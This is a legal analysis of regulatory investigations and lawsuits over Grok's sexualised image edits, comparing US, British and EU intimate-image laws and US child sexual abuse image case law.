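Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, including fake intimate images, and protected users from it. Ofcom's powers have a gap that closely matches the one in X's own rules. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. Ofcom can therefore investigate when the Grok account posts an edited photograph on X, but the duties on illegal content generally don't apply when someone makes the same picture in a private conversation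 with the standalone chatbot. Ofcom said it therefore could not investigate how the standalone service created such images, though it was considering a separate case about age checks for pornography.

Data-protection law applies whether or not anyone shares the picture. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is asking whether the companies used personal data lawfully and whether they had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The law suits edits particularly well because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data before anyone edits it.

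In October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content. It had found that some users could see pornography without proving their age. X fixed that fault, which Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes as not directly related to the reports about Grok. At that point, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

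The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation covers, among other things, whether X assessed Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports X had produced and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

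Whether X had to assess Grok depends on how the law classifies it. Vergnolle found that the company offers the chatbot in three variants. She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. If the Commission agreed, a platform could no longer avoid assessing an image editor by treating it as a separate product. Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened.

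### Lawsuits by and against xAI

St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January, and the case moved to federal court almost immediately, as her lawyers write in C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026). She asked for an order to stop the company from making more deepfakes of her. According to The Verge, xAI responded by suing her in Texas.

On 23 January, a woman filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in California as Jane Doe, on behalf of everyone in her position. It describes women whom Grok undressed and posed sexually in pictures on X, where copies may circulate forever. Four people are pursuing a proposed class action of this kind in San José, and KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI wanted to halt the case there and move it to Texas. X's terms of service were part of that dispute. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*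 reports that the judge refused both requests. xAI also failed to make the women reveal their names, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The second ruling matters because revealing a plaintiff's name could help strangers search for the edited pictures of her.

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. A later complaint, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI used such outputs to train Grok further. If so, deleting an edited picture from X would not end the harm to the person in it.

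xAI has also gone to court as a plaintiff. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. The same month it challenged Minnesota's new ban on nudification technology as a violation of free speech. A judge refused in September to suspend the law, and Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026) covered the ruling. It settled little about speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the decision mainly to xAI's three-month delay in suing and to the absence of irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

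### Whose content an edited photograph is under Section 230

Many of the American suits may depend on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory story on X, the person it defames can generally sue the user but not X. The protection does not apply if the service is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the content. So the outcome depends on whether an edited upload remains the user's content or becomes the company's own.

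The company can argue that the user chose the photograph and typed the instruction, and that Grok would have done nothing without the user. Courts have protected tools that work the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers who write about advertising and AI, mention tools that suggest keywords but leave the choice to the advertiser, and note that the same logic could cover generative AI because its output depends on what the user enters. On this view, Grok is a very powerful version of ordinary photo software, whose makers are not sued over forged pictures.

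The argument against xAI starts from the fact that Grok adds material the user didn't provide, such as the body it generates when it removes a woman's coat. In her complaint, St. Clair argues, "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation." The word "published" matters too, because the Grok account posted the edits. She also claims that Grok is unreasonably dangerous as designed. The Verge describes this claim as a way around Section 230, since a claim about a defective product doesn't depend on who wrote a post.

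In January, Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, doubted that the Grok scandal would necessarily settle this question. No court appears to have ruled on it in a Grok lawsuit yet. The closest decision is in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, where victims of an investment fraud alleged that the fraudsters had used Meta's AI tools to make their advertisements. In March 2026 a California federal court let claims go ahead despite Section 230. The judge reasoned that if the tools had generated the images and text, these could be Meta's own creation. In the judge's example, fraudsters ask for an advertisement promising huge weekly returns, and the tool adds a slogan about no longer living from one paycheck to the next. The judge attributed that slogan entirely to Meta ("it was all Meta") because the fraudsters hadn't thought of it.

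The ruling is less helpful to people in edited photographs than it first appears, because the judge stressed that the fraudulent content came from the tool, with only inspiration from the user. A user who tells Grok to take off a woman's coat has asked for exactly what makes the picture unlawful, so xAI could argue that the user is responsible for it. The women could answer that the user asked for a nude picture but did not make one, just as someone who commissions a forgery does not paint it.

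The second answer seems stronger, largely because of the words "in part". Section 230 doesn't require a court to find a single author, so the user and xAI can both be responsible. This makes xAI's suit against the man who used Grok weaker evidence that he alone is responsible. The suit is compatible with the claims against xAI, because he may be liable for requesting the material and xAI for producing it. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) nevertheless mocks the company for suing over the problem for which others are suing it.

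A sensible test would be whether the edit added the element that makes the picture unlawful. Suppose a man uploads a real intimate photograph of his former girlfriend and asks for it to be brightened. Everything wrong with the picture was there before the edit, so the case for treating it as his content is strong. If he uploads her school portrait and asks for a nude, the wrong begins with the edit. Both requests are transformations, but they differ in how much the company contributes to the harm.

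Liability can also depend on whether a court calls the company a creator or only a contributor. Baran and colleagues explain that a claim for helping someone else break the law usually requires proof that the company knew about the violation or intended it. Some claims against a creator need no such proof. This difference could decide many cases, because a company whose tool makes thousands of edits an hour could plausibly say it knew nothing about any particular one.

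*Bouck* doesn't bind other courts, and the judge had to accept the victims' allegations as true at that stage. Atkins (2026) reported in *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* that the judge dismissed part of the case and saw a factual dispute about how much Meta's tools had contributed. That dispute should be easier to resolve in a Grok case than in most, because a court can compare the original photograph with the edited one.

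## Intimate-image laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The lawsuits over Grok leave open whether an edited photograph is the user's content or the company's. This question mostly doesn't matter under laws on *intimate images*, because they depend on whom the finished picture shows. An intimate image is a picture of a person nude, partly nude or in a sexual act. The laws define the term slightly differently, but they differ more in what they forbid. US federal law punishes people who publish such pictures, the law of England and Wales also punishes people who make fake ones, and the European Union has banned AI systems that produce them.

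| Law | What it targets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US), criminal part | Publishing an intimate image, or threatening to | In force since May 2025 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US), removal part | Platforms that leave a reported image up | In force since May 2026 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (England and Wales) | Making a fake intimate image, or asking for one | In force since 6 February 2026 |
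| Crime and Policing Act 2026 (Britain) | Making or supplying nudification tools | Passed in April 2026; starting date unclear |
| Amendment to the AI Act (EU) | Supplying or using AI systems that make such images | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Minnesota's nudification law (US state) | Nudification technology | Not suspended; xAI's appeal is pending |

### Digital forgeries in American law

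The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created separate offences for real intimate pictures and for *digital forgeries*. A digital forgery is an intimate picture of an identifiable person made with AI, other software or any other technological means, including by "adapting, modifying, manipulating, or altering an authentic visual depiction". The definition covers both a nude made from a holiday photograph and one made from a text prompt naming the person, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove which method was used.

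The Act takes its definition of "intimate" from a 2022 law that lets people sue over leaked pictures. That definition includes uncovered genitals, an adult woman's bare nipple and sexually explicit conduct.

The person must also be identifiable, which means they appear in at least part of the picture, together with their face, their likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a unique birthmark. A woman whose face has been cropped out is still identifiable if a recognisable tattoo is visible. In a typical fake nude, the face identifies the person even though the body is invented.

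A digital forgery must also be "indistinguishable" from an authentic picture of that person to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole. This excludes explicit cartoons and crude collages, however humiliating. The Act also covers more pictures as image tools improve, since a fake with a visible error, such as a sixth finger, might have failed the test.

Labeled images are harder to classify because the definition doesn't settle whether a label is part of the picture. Suppose somebody posts a realistic nude of a colleague with "made with AI" printed across the bottom. If the label is part of the picture "as a whole", nobody would mistake the picture for an authentic photograph, and it may not be a forgery. A court could instead treat the label as a comment on the picture. That seems the better reading, because otherwise anyone could avoid the law by adding a label.

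### Publishing and making

To convict someone over a digital forgery of an adult, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without that adult's consent. The publication must also have caused psychological, financial or reputational harm, or been meant to. The picture must not be a matter of public concern, and what it shows must not be something that the adult "voluntarily exposed" in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

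The last of these conditions makes more sense for real pictures than for fakes. A defendant might argue that a fake nude of an adult performer shows nothing new because she has already exposed her body commercially. The better answer is that the fake shows a scene she never took part in. Consent to making a picture doesn't count as consent to publishing it, so a woman who lets her partner create a fake nude of her for private use keeps her protection if he posts it.

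Making or keeping a fake nude of someone is not an offence under this Act, but threatening to publish it in order to intimidate or blackmail them is. The Act doesn't define "publish", so it is unclear whether sending a picture privately to one friend counts.

Congress probably had good reasons to limit the law to publication. The harm is easier to prove once other people have seen the pictures, and a law against images kept private would face stronger free-speech objections. But the colleague may reasonably feel wronged before anyone else sees the pictures, and by the time a man publishes them, it may be too late to protect her.

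She may also be unable to sue him under federal law. NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the association of state attorneys general, points out that the Act gives individuals no express right to sue. The 2022 law does, but whether that law covers forgeries is unsettled. Congress left it unchanged while creating separate offences for forgeries, which suggests that it covers only real pictures. But Congress also defined a digital forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the term the 2022 law uses.

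The second reading also fits the rest of the Act better. Platforms must remove "intimate visual depictions", and the removal rules don't mention forgeries separately. If the term covered only real pictures, platforms would have no duty to remove fake ones, which would be absurd in an Act whose full title includes the word "Deepfakes".

### Removal within 48 hours

Since May 2026, the person shown, or someone they authorise, has been able to send a platform a signed request for removal. They must include information that helps the platform find the picture and a statement that they believe in good faith that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and to make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies". A slightly cropped copy isn't identical, so the person may need to send another request for it.

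The duty applies to websites and apps that primarily provide a forum for users' content, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It doesn't apply to email or broadband providers. It covers X, but probably not a chatbot that gives a picture to one user in a private conversation. Ofcom's powers over Grok in Britain have a similar gap.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this part and can act against non-profit organisations as well as companies. Just after the duty began, it sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC tells people to complain to it if a platform has not acted after 48 hours. These early steps are not penalties, and they do not show how many pictures platforms have taken down.

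### Mistakes, satire and removal without review

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the removal system may reach more content than the criminal offences do. The Act's text supports this concern, because a prosecutor has to prove harm and show that the picture isn't a matter of public concern, whereas a removal request requires neither. A newspaper could lawfully publish a photograph of prisoners stripped by guards, but a platform that received a request to remove the same photograph would have no express exception to rely on.

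Satire has a similar problem. A cartoonist who draws a president as the naked emperor from the old story is unlikely to be prosecuted, because nobody would mistake the drawing for a photograph. But the removal rules don't repeat the "indistinguishable" test. A platform might still conclude that Congress didn't mean to cover such a drawing, but it would have two days to decide and little reason to risk leaving the drawing up.

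The incentives can be put in a formula. Let $q$ be the probability that a complaint is valid, $F$ the cost to the platform of leaving up a picture that it should have removed, and $L$ the cost of removing a lawful one. Leaving the picture up is cheaper only if

$$q\,F < (1-q)\,L, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q < \frac{L}{L+F}$$

If $F$ is 1,000 times as large as $L$, the platform should remove any picture for which the complaint has more than about a 0.1% chance of being valid. The Act keeps $L$ low by protecting platforms from liability for good-faith removals, even of lawful pictures. $F$ may be lower than critics fear, because the FTC can penalise only a failure to "reasonably comply", which should excuse some honest mistakes. Even so, a large platform loses very little by removing a single lawful post.

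Unlike American copyright law, the Act also has no procedure for the person who posted the picture to object. It has no specific penalty for a false request either, so an angry politician or business rival could have a lawful picture removed with little risk.

Those on the victims' side mainly reply that the harm happens quickly. A fake nude can reach everyone in an office in an afternoon, and nobody can make those people forget it, whereas a platform can restore a wrongly removed cartoon. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been targeted with deepfakes, responded to Europe's new ban by asking for protection instead of "another promise". Global Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* argues that the Act closes a gap for pictures of minors, because some intimate pictures had not met the legal definition of child sexual abuse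 material.

The need for speed is a convincing reason to remove a picture before anyone has fully reviewed the complaint, but not to deny the uploader an appeal afterwards. A platform could take the picture down within 48 hours and keep it down during the appeal, which would do very little harm to a genuine victim.

### Britain's offence of making a fake

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without that adult's consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that the adult consents. The image must look like, or include something that looks like, a photograph or film of the person, and must appear to show them in an intimate state. Creating it is an offence even if nobody else sees it, so someone who made such images and kept them on a laptop would be guilty under this law without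 violating the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

The maximum prison sentence is currently six months, a quarter of the American maximum for publishing. A defendant can escape conviction by proving a "reasonable excuse", which the Act does not define. Parliament evidently expected difficulties, since it gave ministers two years to review how the defence works.

Asking someone to make such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it or the person asked lives abroad. Accepting an offer to make one can count as asking. Asking for such an image to include or leave out something in particular, such as a former girlfriend's tattoo, is also an offence.

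Having both offences makes it less important whether the user or the company creates the picture, a question American courts are struggling with in the Grok cases. If the user who types the prompt creates it, the first offence applies. If the company creates it, the second offence may apply, because the user may have asked the company to do so. The second route is less certain because Parliament wrote the rule for requests to "persons", and a court might not treat a prompt to an automatic system as such a request.

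A separate offence of sharing intimate images covers both real pictures and realistic fakes. Britain has also considered a removal rule like the American one. *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'*, an April 2026 briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a proposed 48-hour limit for removal, with platforms also using digital fingerprints to stop people from uploading the same picture again. Fingerprinting would deal with repeat uploads better than the American duty to look for known identical copies.

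### Edits that reveal nothing new

The British offence of creating a fake contains an important exception for editing. Modifying a photograph of a person doesn't count as creating a purported intimate image if the result shows no intimate content and no person that the photograph didn't already show. With $I(y)$ for the set of intimate things visible in the original photograph and $I(x)$ for those in the result, an edit that adds no new person is outside the offence when

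$$I(x) \subseteq I(y)$$

If a user supplies no photograph, $I(y)$ is empty, so any intimate content in the result is new. The same test therefore works for both editing and generation, without treating either as more suspicious.

The European Union uses nearly the same test. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban on nudification to the AI Act, changing a picture doesn't count as manipulation if the change neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of any sexual activity. The regulation's introductory notes mention changing the background, adding a text heading and adjusting contrast or brightness as permitted edits.

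Both laws therefore treat brightening a real intimate photograph differently from turning a school portrait into a nude. Removing a black bar that hides a woman's breasts would be forbidden, because it reveals something the original picture didn't show. Sharpening a very blurred nude is less clear. A generative tool invents detail to replace what was lost, so the result may expose more than the original even if the user asked only for a clearer picture.

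The exceptions also allow an edit that many people would find abusive. A man could replace the bedroom in a nude photograph his girlfriend sent him with her office. Her body is no more exposed than before, so neither test would rule out the edit. He would commit the sharing offence if he sent the result to her colleagues, but the new background might be the most harmful part of what he did.

American law has no such exception. Read literally, it makes a real nude a digital forgery once someone brightens it, since the result is an altered picture that looks authentic. This rarely matters for publishing, where the maximum sentence is the same for authentic pictures and forgeries. It could matter for threats, where the maximum is two years for an authentic picture but 18 months for a forgery. A blackmailer who brightened a stolen photograph before threatening to post it might argue for the lower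 limit. A court would probably resist that argument, but a rule like the British one would prevent it.

### What the EU ban covers

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December. The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Unlike the American and British rules on pictures, it also covers audio, so an AI-made recording of someone's voice in a sexual encounter could fall within it.

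The EU requires the person's face, voice or body to be credible, but not the setting, whereas the American Act judges the picture as a whole. A lifelike nude of a senator riding a dragon would qualify in the EU, but an American court could hardly call it indistinguishable from an authentic photograph. The EU's approach protects the senator better, because viewers can still stare at the realistic body even if they know the dragon is fake.

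The regulation describes the ban as a justified limit on free expression, partly because the ban excludes cartoons and consensual pictures. It also lets doctors make medical images with the patient's consent or, in exceptional cases, without it when the patient can't consent, such as in an emergency. These rules serve a surgeon planning a breast reconstruction better than a filter that refuses every nude image.

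The ban on use applies only to a "deployer", which under the AI Act excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph is therefore outside this ban, and whether he has committed a crime depends on national law. The regulation does not rule out criminal prosecution, and a 2024 EU directive requires member states to punish people who make and share such pictures, with a deadline in June 2027.

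### Five pictures under three laws

The table applies the rules to four pictures of adults and to the bikini edit that users often requested from Grok. It assumes that nobody consented and that the other conditions for each offence are met.

| Picture | TAKE IT DOWN Act | England and Wales | EU ban on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real nude that somebody leaks | Crime to publish; platform must remove it on request | Crime to share; the offence of making a fake doesn't apply | Outside the ban, because no AI system made it |
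| A clothed photograph edited into a realistic nude | Crime to publish, but not to make; removal on request | Crime to make, request or share | Within the ban |
| A realistic nude of a named celebrity, made from words alone | Crime to publish, but not to make; removal on request | Crime to make, request or share | Within the ban |
| A nude of an invented person who happens to resemble someone | Probably no crime; a removal request is still possible | Probably no crime | Probably outside the ban |
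| A clothed photograph edited to show the person in an ordinary bikini | Outside the Act | Probably outside the offences | Outside the ban |

Every law treats the second and third pictures the same way. This is sensible, because the celebrity's embarrassment doesn't depend on whether the user uploaded her portrait or the developer trained the model on a thousand pictures of her. The finished picture often doesn't show which happened, so if the law required an upload, investigators would need the tool's logs. An abuser could also avoid such a law by using a model that someone else had already fine-tuned on her face.

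Images of invented people are the hardest case. In the United States the publisher must act knowingly, and in England and Wales the maker must intentionally create an image of another person, so an accidental resemblance shouldn't be a crime. That changes if the user keeps adjusting a description until the result looks like a neighbour, or posts the picture with the neighbour's name under it. A neighbour might also believe in good faith that an accidental likeness is a picture of her and ask the platform to remove it. The platform can't easily prove her wrong within 48 hours, so it may well remove a lawful picture of an invented person.

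Whether these laws cover a bikini edit depends on how they define "intimate". The American definition requires uncovered intimate parts or sexual conduct, and the EU regulation expressly excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. In England and Wales, a picture of someone in only their underwear can count as intimate, but an exception for things ordinarily seen in public should cover a normal bikini. A user in London could therefore commit a crime by asking for lace underwear, but probably not by asking for a bikini of the same size.

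Small changes to the garment can also affect whether a law covers an edited image. The EU's list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks, but the American definition doesn't, so an edit that puts someone in a thong might fall under the EU's ban. In England and Wales, wet or transparent fabric can count as exposure.

A woman whose photo is edited by strangers to show her in an opaque bikini may be just as humiliated as if the fabric were transparent. But a much broader legal definition of an intimate image would also cover holiday pictures and swimwear advertisements. X's January 2026 rule, which blocked edits that put real people in bikinis, was stricter on this point than any of the three laws. A company can justify such a rule more easily than a legislature can, because wrongly refusing an edit does less harm than wrongly imprisoning someone.

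### How bans on tools bring the method back

The difference between editing and generating hardly matters when a court judges a finished picture, because the court can look at the picture and decide whom it shows. The difference becomes important when a regulator examines an image tool before anyone has used it, because the regulator has to consider what the tool can do and how people are likely to use it.

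The EU forbids companies to supply an AI system whose purpose is to make the prohibited material, such as an app advertised as removing clothes. It also forbids them to supply a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification.

The second situation affects general image tools. A company whose generator accepts only text already has to guard against nudes of celebrities, whose faces the model may know. If the company lets users upload images, it has to protect private people too, so the same model needs stronger safeguards.

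A company can choose among several safeguards, such as removing sexual pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse and checking its output. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood in the particular case. People will dispute how low that likelihood must be, because even a rare failure may count as reproducible if a user can keep trying.

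Fine-tuned models also make the phrase "significant technical modification" important. A developer could argue that adding a private individual's face to an open model is a significant change made by somebody else. A regulator could answer that downloading a ready-made file and selecting it from a menu takes no technical skill. Under the regulation, the way a developer releases a system, including as open source, can affect which corrective measures are reasonable, but the regulation doesn't specify which modifications count as significant.

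Companies that deliberately offer realistic nudes of real people need a reliable way to ask the person shown for consent and to prove that the person gave it.

According to the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, Britain's new offence also covers making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool or service that can generate fake intimate images or help to do so. Courts will also be able to order people convicted of intimate-image abuse to delete images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes possession alone an offence for tools that create child abuse images.

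The start date of the British offence for adult images is less clear. According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, the Act became law on 29 April, but only certain provisions started on 29 June. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) announced guidance for police on the tool offences but gave no start date for them. The guidance suggests that the offences have begun or soon will, but it doesn't prove either.

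Minnesota has taken the same approach within the United States with its ban on nudification technology, which xAI is challenging. A 2025 version of the bill defined the banned process as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original didn't show. That definition suits an app that undresses an uploaded photograph, but it is harder to apply to a celebrity nude generated from a text prompt, which may have no single original.

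Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law, thinks people should shun nudification apps and those who use them, but calls Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. He also worries that it lets Elon Musk pose as a defender of free speech. Overbreadth is a more serious objection to a ban on software than to a ban on publishing a particular fake nude, because banning software can also restrict the lawful pictures it makes. The EU reduces this problem by allowing tools with other purposes if they have adequate safeguards, though a cautious company may still block a lot of lawful content.

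NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification websites were still available on the afternoon the EU's ban took effect. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found this in research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. Schilling compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The ten sites together had more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU.

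One day is too short to judge enforcement, although the operators had known about the ban since the summer. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. Fines of that size should worry a large developer, but an anonymous operator outside Europe may never pay them. The one site that had apparently gone offline was governed by Estonian law. To reach the other sites, the Commission may need help from the companies that lead people to them. It has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing nudification tools from spreading.

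## US law on child sexual abuse images made from photographs and from nothing

Intimate-image laws treat a realistic fake nude of an adult the same way whether someone made it from a photograph or from words. American law on child sexual abuse images can't always do that, because the First Amendment limits what Congress may ban. Congress can ban sexual images of children outright if they involve a real child. If the child is invented, Congress can generally ban the image only if it is obscene, and perhaps not even then if the owner just keeps it at home. An AI edit of a real child's photograph and an AI image of an invented child can therefore look alike but differ in constitutional status.

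### Why a real child matters

The reasoning began with *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a case about the sale of two films. Until then, states had relied mainly on obscenity law. Under the Supreme Court's test, material is obscene if, by community standards, it appeals to a prurient interest, and if it also shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *Ferber* the Court let states ban sexual images of children without proving that the images met this test.

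The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Mecham* (2020), a federal appeals ruling on altered photographs, sets out the Supreme Court's reasons for excluding child sexual abuse images from First Amendment protection. Governments have a compelling interest in protecting children, circulating the images compounds the abuse by spreading a permanent record of it, and selling them creates a motive to make more. The Court also thought that the images had very little value and that excluding them was consistent with its earlier decisions on categories such as libel.

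In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court went further and let states punish people for possessing these images at home. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) bars states from punishing someone merely for having obscene material at home, but the Court made an exception because Ohio wanted to protect the children in the pictures rather than the owner's mind, which had been Georgia's aim.

### The 2002 decision on virtual images

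In 1996 Congress widened the federal ban to cover any sexually explicit picture that merely "appears to be" of a child. It separately banned photographs altered to make an identifiable child seem to take part in sexual conduct. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry challenged the "appears to be" wording and won at the Supreme Court in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

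The Court reasoned that *Ferber* was based on how the images were made, not on what they showed. A wholly virtual image doesn't record abuse, and it depicts no real child whom its circulation could injure. The 1996 wording also covered films in which young-looking adults play teenagers, and the Court noted that teenage sexuality is a theme of serious literature, including *Romeo and Juliet*.

The government had four other arguments. It said abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, but the Court answered that the state can't ban speech fit for adults just because a child might get hold of it. It said the images would encourage abusers, but the Court found only a remote connection between the images and actual abuse. It said a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, which the Court thought implausible because few producers would risk prosecution by abusing a real child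 if virtual images were a perfect substitute. Finally, the government feared that it could no longer prove that a realistic image showed a real child. The Court answered that the government can't suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

Six justices voted against the ban on computer-generated images. According to RCFP, a press-freedom group, Justice O'Connor agreed with them about images of young-looking adults but would have upheld the ban on computer-generated ones. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented, thought making the existing laws enforceable was a compelling aim.

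The challengers didn't contest the ban on altered photographs of identifiable children, as the ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* noted at the time, so the Court left it in place without ruling on it. The Court remarked, however, that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to those in *Ferber*. This remark isn't binding, and appeals courts have disagreed about how broadly to apply it.

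### The definition since 2003

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. The U.S. Code's *§ 2256. Definitions for chapter* now defines "child pornography", the statute's term, in three parts.

| Limb | What it covers | Does it require a real child? |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | An image whose production involved a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct | Yes |
| (B) | A digital or computer-generated image that is, or is indistinguishable from, one of a minor in such conduct | No |
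| (C) | An image created, adapted or modified so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in such conduct | Yes, but the child need not have taken part |

The PROTECT Act narrowed limb (B) by replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from". An image now falls under limb (B) only if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor, and drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings are excluded. The new wording still covers realistic pictures of invented children, so it doesn't remove the Court's objection. Congress tried to address this by adding a defence for defendants who prove that no actual child was used in making the image. That defence isn't available when the image shows an identifiable minor.

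Limb (C) depends on whether a real child is recognisable in the result. It covers images that were "created" as well as those that were edited, so it doesn't require an upload. If someone fine-tunes a model on a girl's school photographs and then types a prompt, the result can fall under limb (C) as easily as an edited photograph. The girl must be recognisable, by much the same test as in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the prosecutor doesn't have to prove who she is. If someone uploads her photograph and the system changes it until nobody could recognise her, limb (C) no longer applies.

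The definition of an "identifiable minor" leaves a gap for adults depicted as children. The person must have been under 18 when the image was created or altered, or someone must have used a picture of them as a minor to make the image. A picture of an adult actress as a child may meet neither condition. In June 2026, a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man who had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as minors, according to the Justice Department (2026). Prosecutors treated those pictures as obscene, so they did not have to prove that the women met the definition.

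The PROTECT Act also responded to the 2002 decision by creating an obscenity offence, *18 USC 1466A*. It is a crime under this section to produce, distribute, receive or possess an obscene image of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor doesn't exist. Unlike limb (B), the offence also covers drawings. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime pictures, reasoning that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images of real or fictional children. However, a jury must find each charged image obscene, which *Ferber* doesn't require when a real child is involved.

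### Appeals courts on altered photographs

Federal appeals courts, called circuits, have given different reasons for punishing people who turn photographs of real children into sexual images, and each court's rulings are binding only in its own region. The three leading cases all involved men who had put children's faces on sexual images of adults. None of the children had taken part in anything sexual.

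In *US v. Hotaling* (2011), the Second Circuit held that sexually explicit images using the faces of real minors have no First Amendment protection. The defendant had used photographs of six girls, some from a family computer he was repairing and others taken by his daughters and their friends. He argued that the images only recorded his fantasies. The court replied that the girls were the only recognisable people in them and that he had added their real names to many. Nobody had shown that he distributed the images, but he had prepared some for a website.

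The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Anderson* (2014) upheld, on narrower grounds, the conviction of a defendant who had sent an altered image to his eleven-year-old half-sister. Four years earlier, in *United States v. Stevens*, the Supreme Court had refused to remove First Amendment protection from videos of animal cruelty, explaining that child pornography was a special case because its production was closely tied to the crime of child abuse. The Eighth Circuit concluded that Anderson's image fell outside that special case because it was made from a picture of two adults, so nobody had abused a child to make it. The Eighth Circuit had earlier ruled against a defendant whose altered image combined one boy's face with another boy's body, because that image did record a crime.

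But the government can still punish constitutionally protected speech if it shows, under strict scrutiny, that the restriction serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do. The Eighth Circuit found that the government had met this burden. It reasoned that the image harmed the girl directly, whereas the harms in the 2002 case depended on what some future viewer might do, and that the only effective way to protect her was to forbid the defendant from sending the image.

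In *Mecham*, the defendant had used photographs of his four granddaughters, and police found more than 30,000 altered files. Prosecutors charged him only with possession. The Fifth Circuit followed the Second Circuit and ruled that the First Amendment doesn't protect an image of an identifiable child, because the image threatens the child's reputation and emotional well-being. It didn't think the Supreme Court would have abandoned that reason in one paragraph of *Stevens*, a case about depictions of animal cruelty. It also noted that the ordinary definition of child pornography has never required a sexual assault. A man who secretly films a child in a bathroom and crops the pictures to make them sexual can be guilty even if the child noticed nothing. If *Stevens* protected every image that recorded no abuse, it might protect those pictures too.

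The bathroom example makes the Fifth Circuit's reading more convincing, but the two kinds of harm are still not identical, as the court acknowledged when it reviewed the sentence. The trial judge had applied a sentencing increase for images portraying sadistic conduct. The Fifth Circuit removed it because the children hadn't suffered pain when the images were made. This lowered the recommended range from 97–121 months to 63–78 months.

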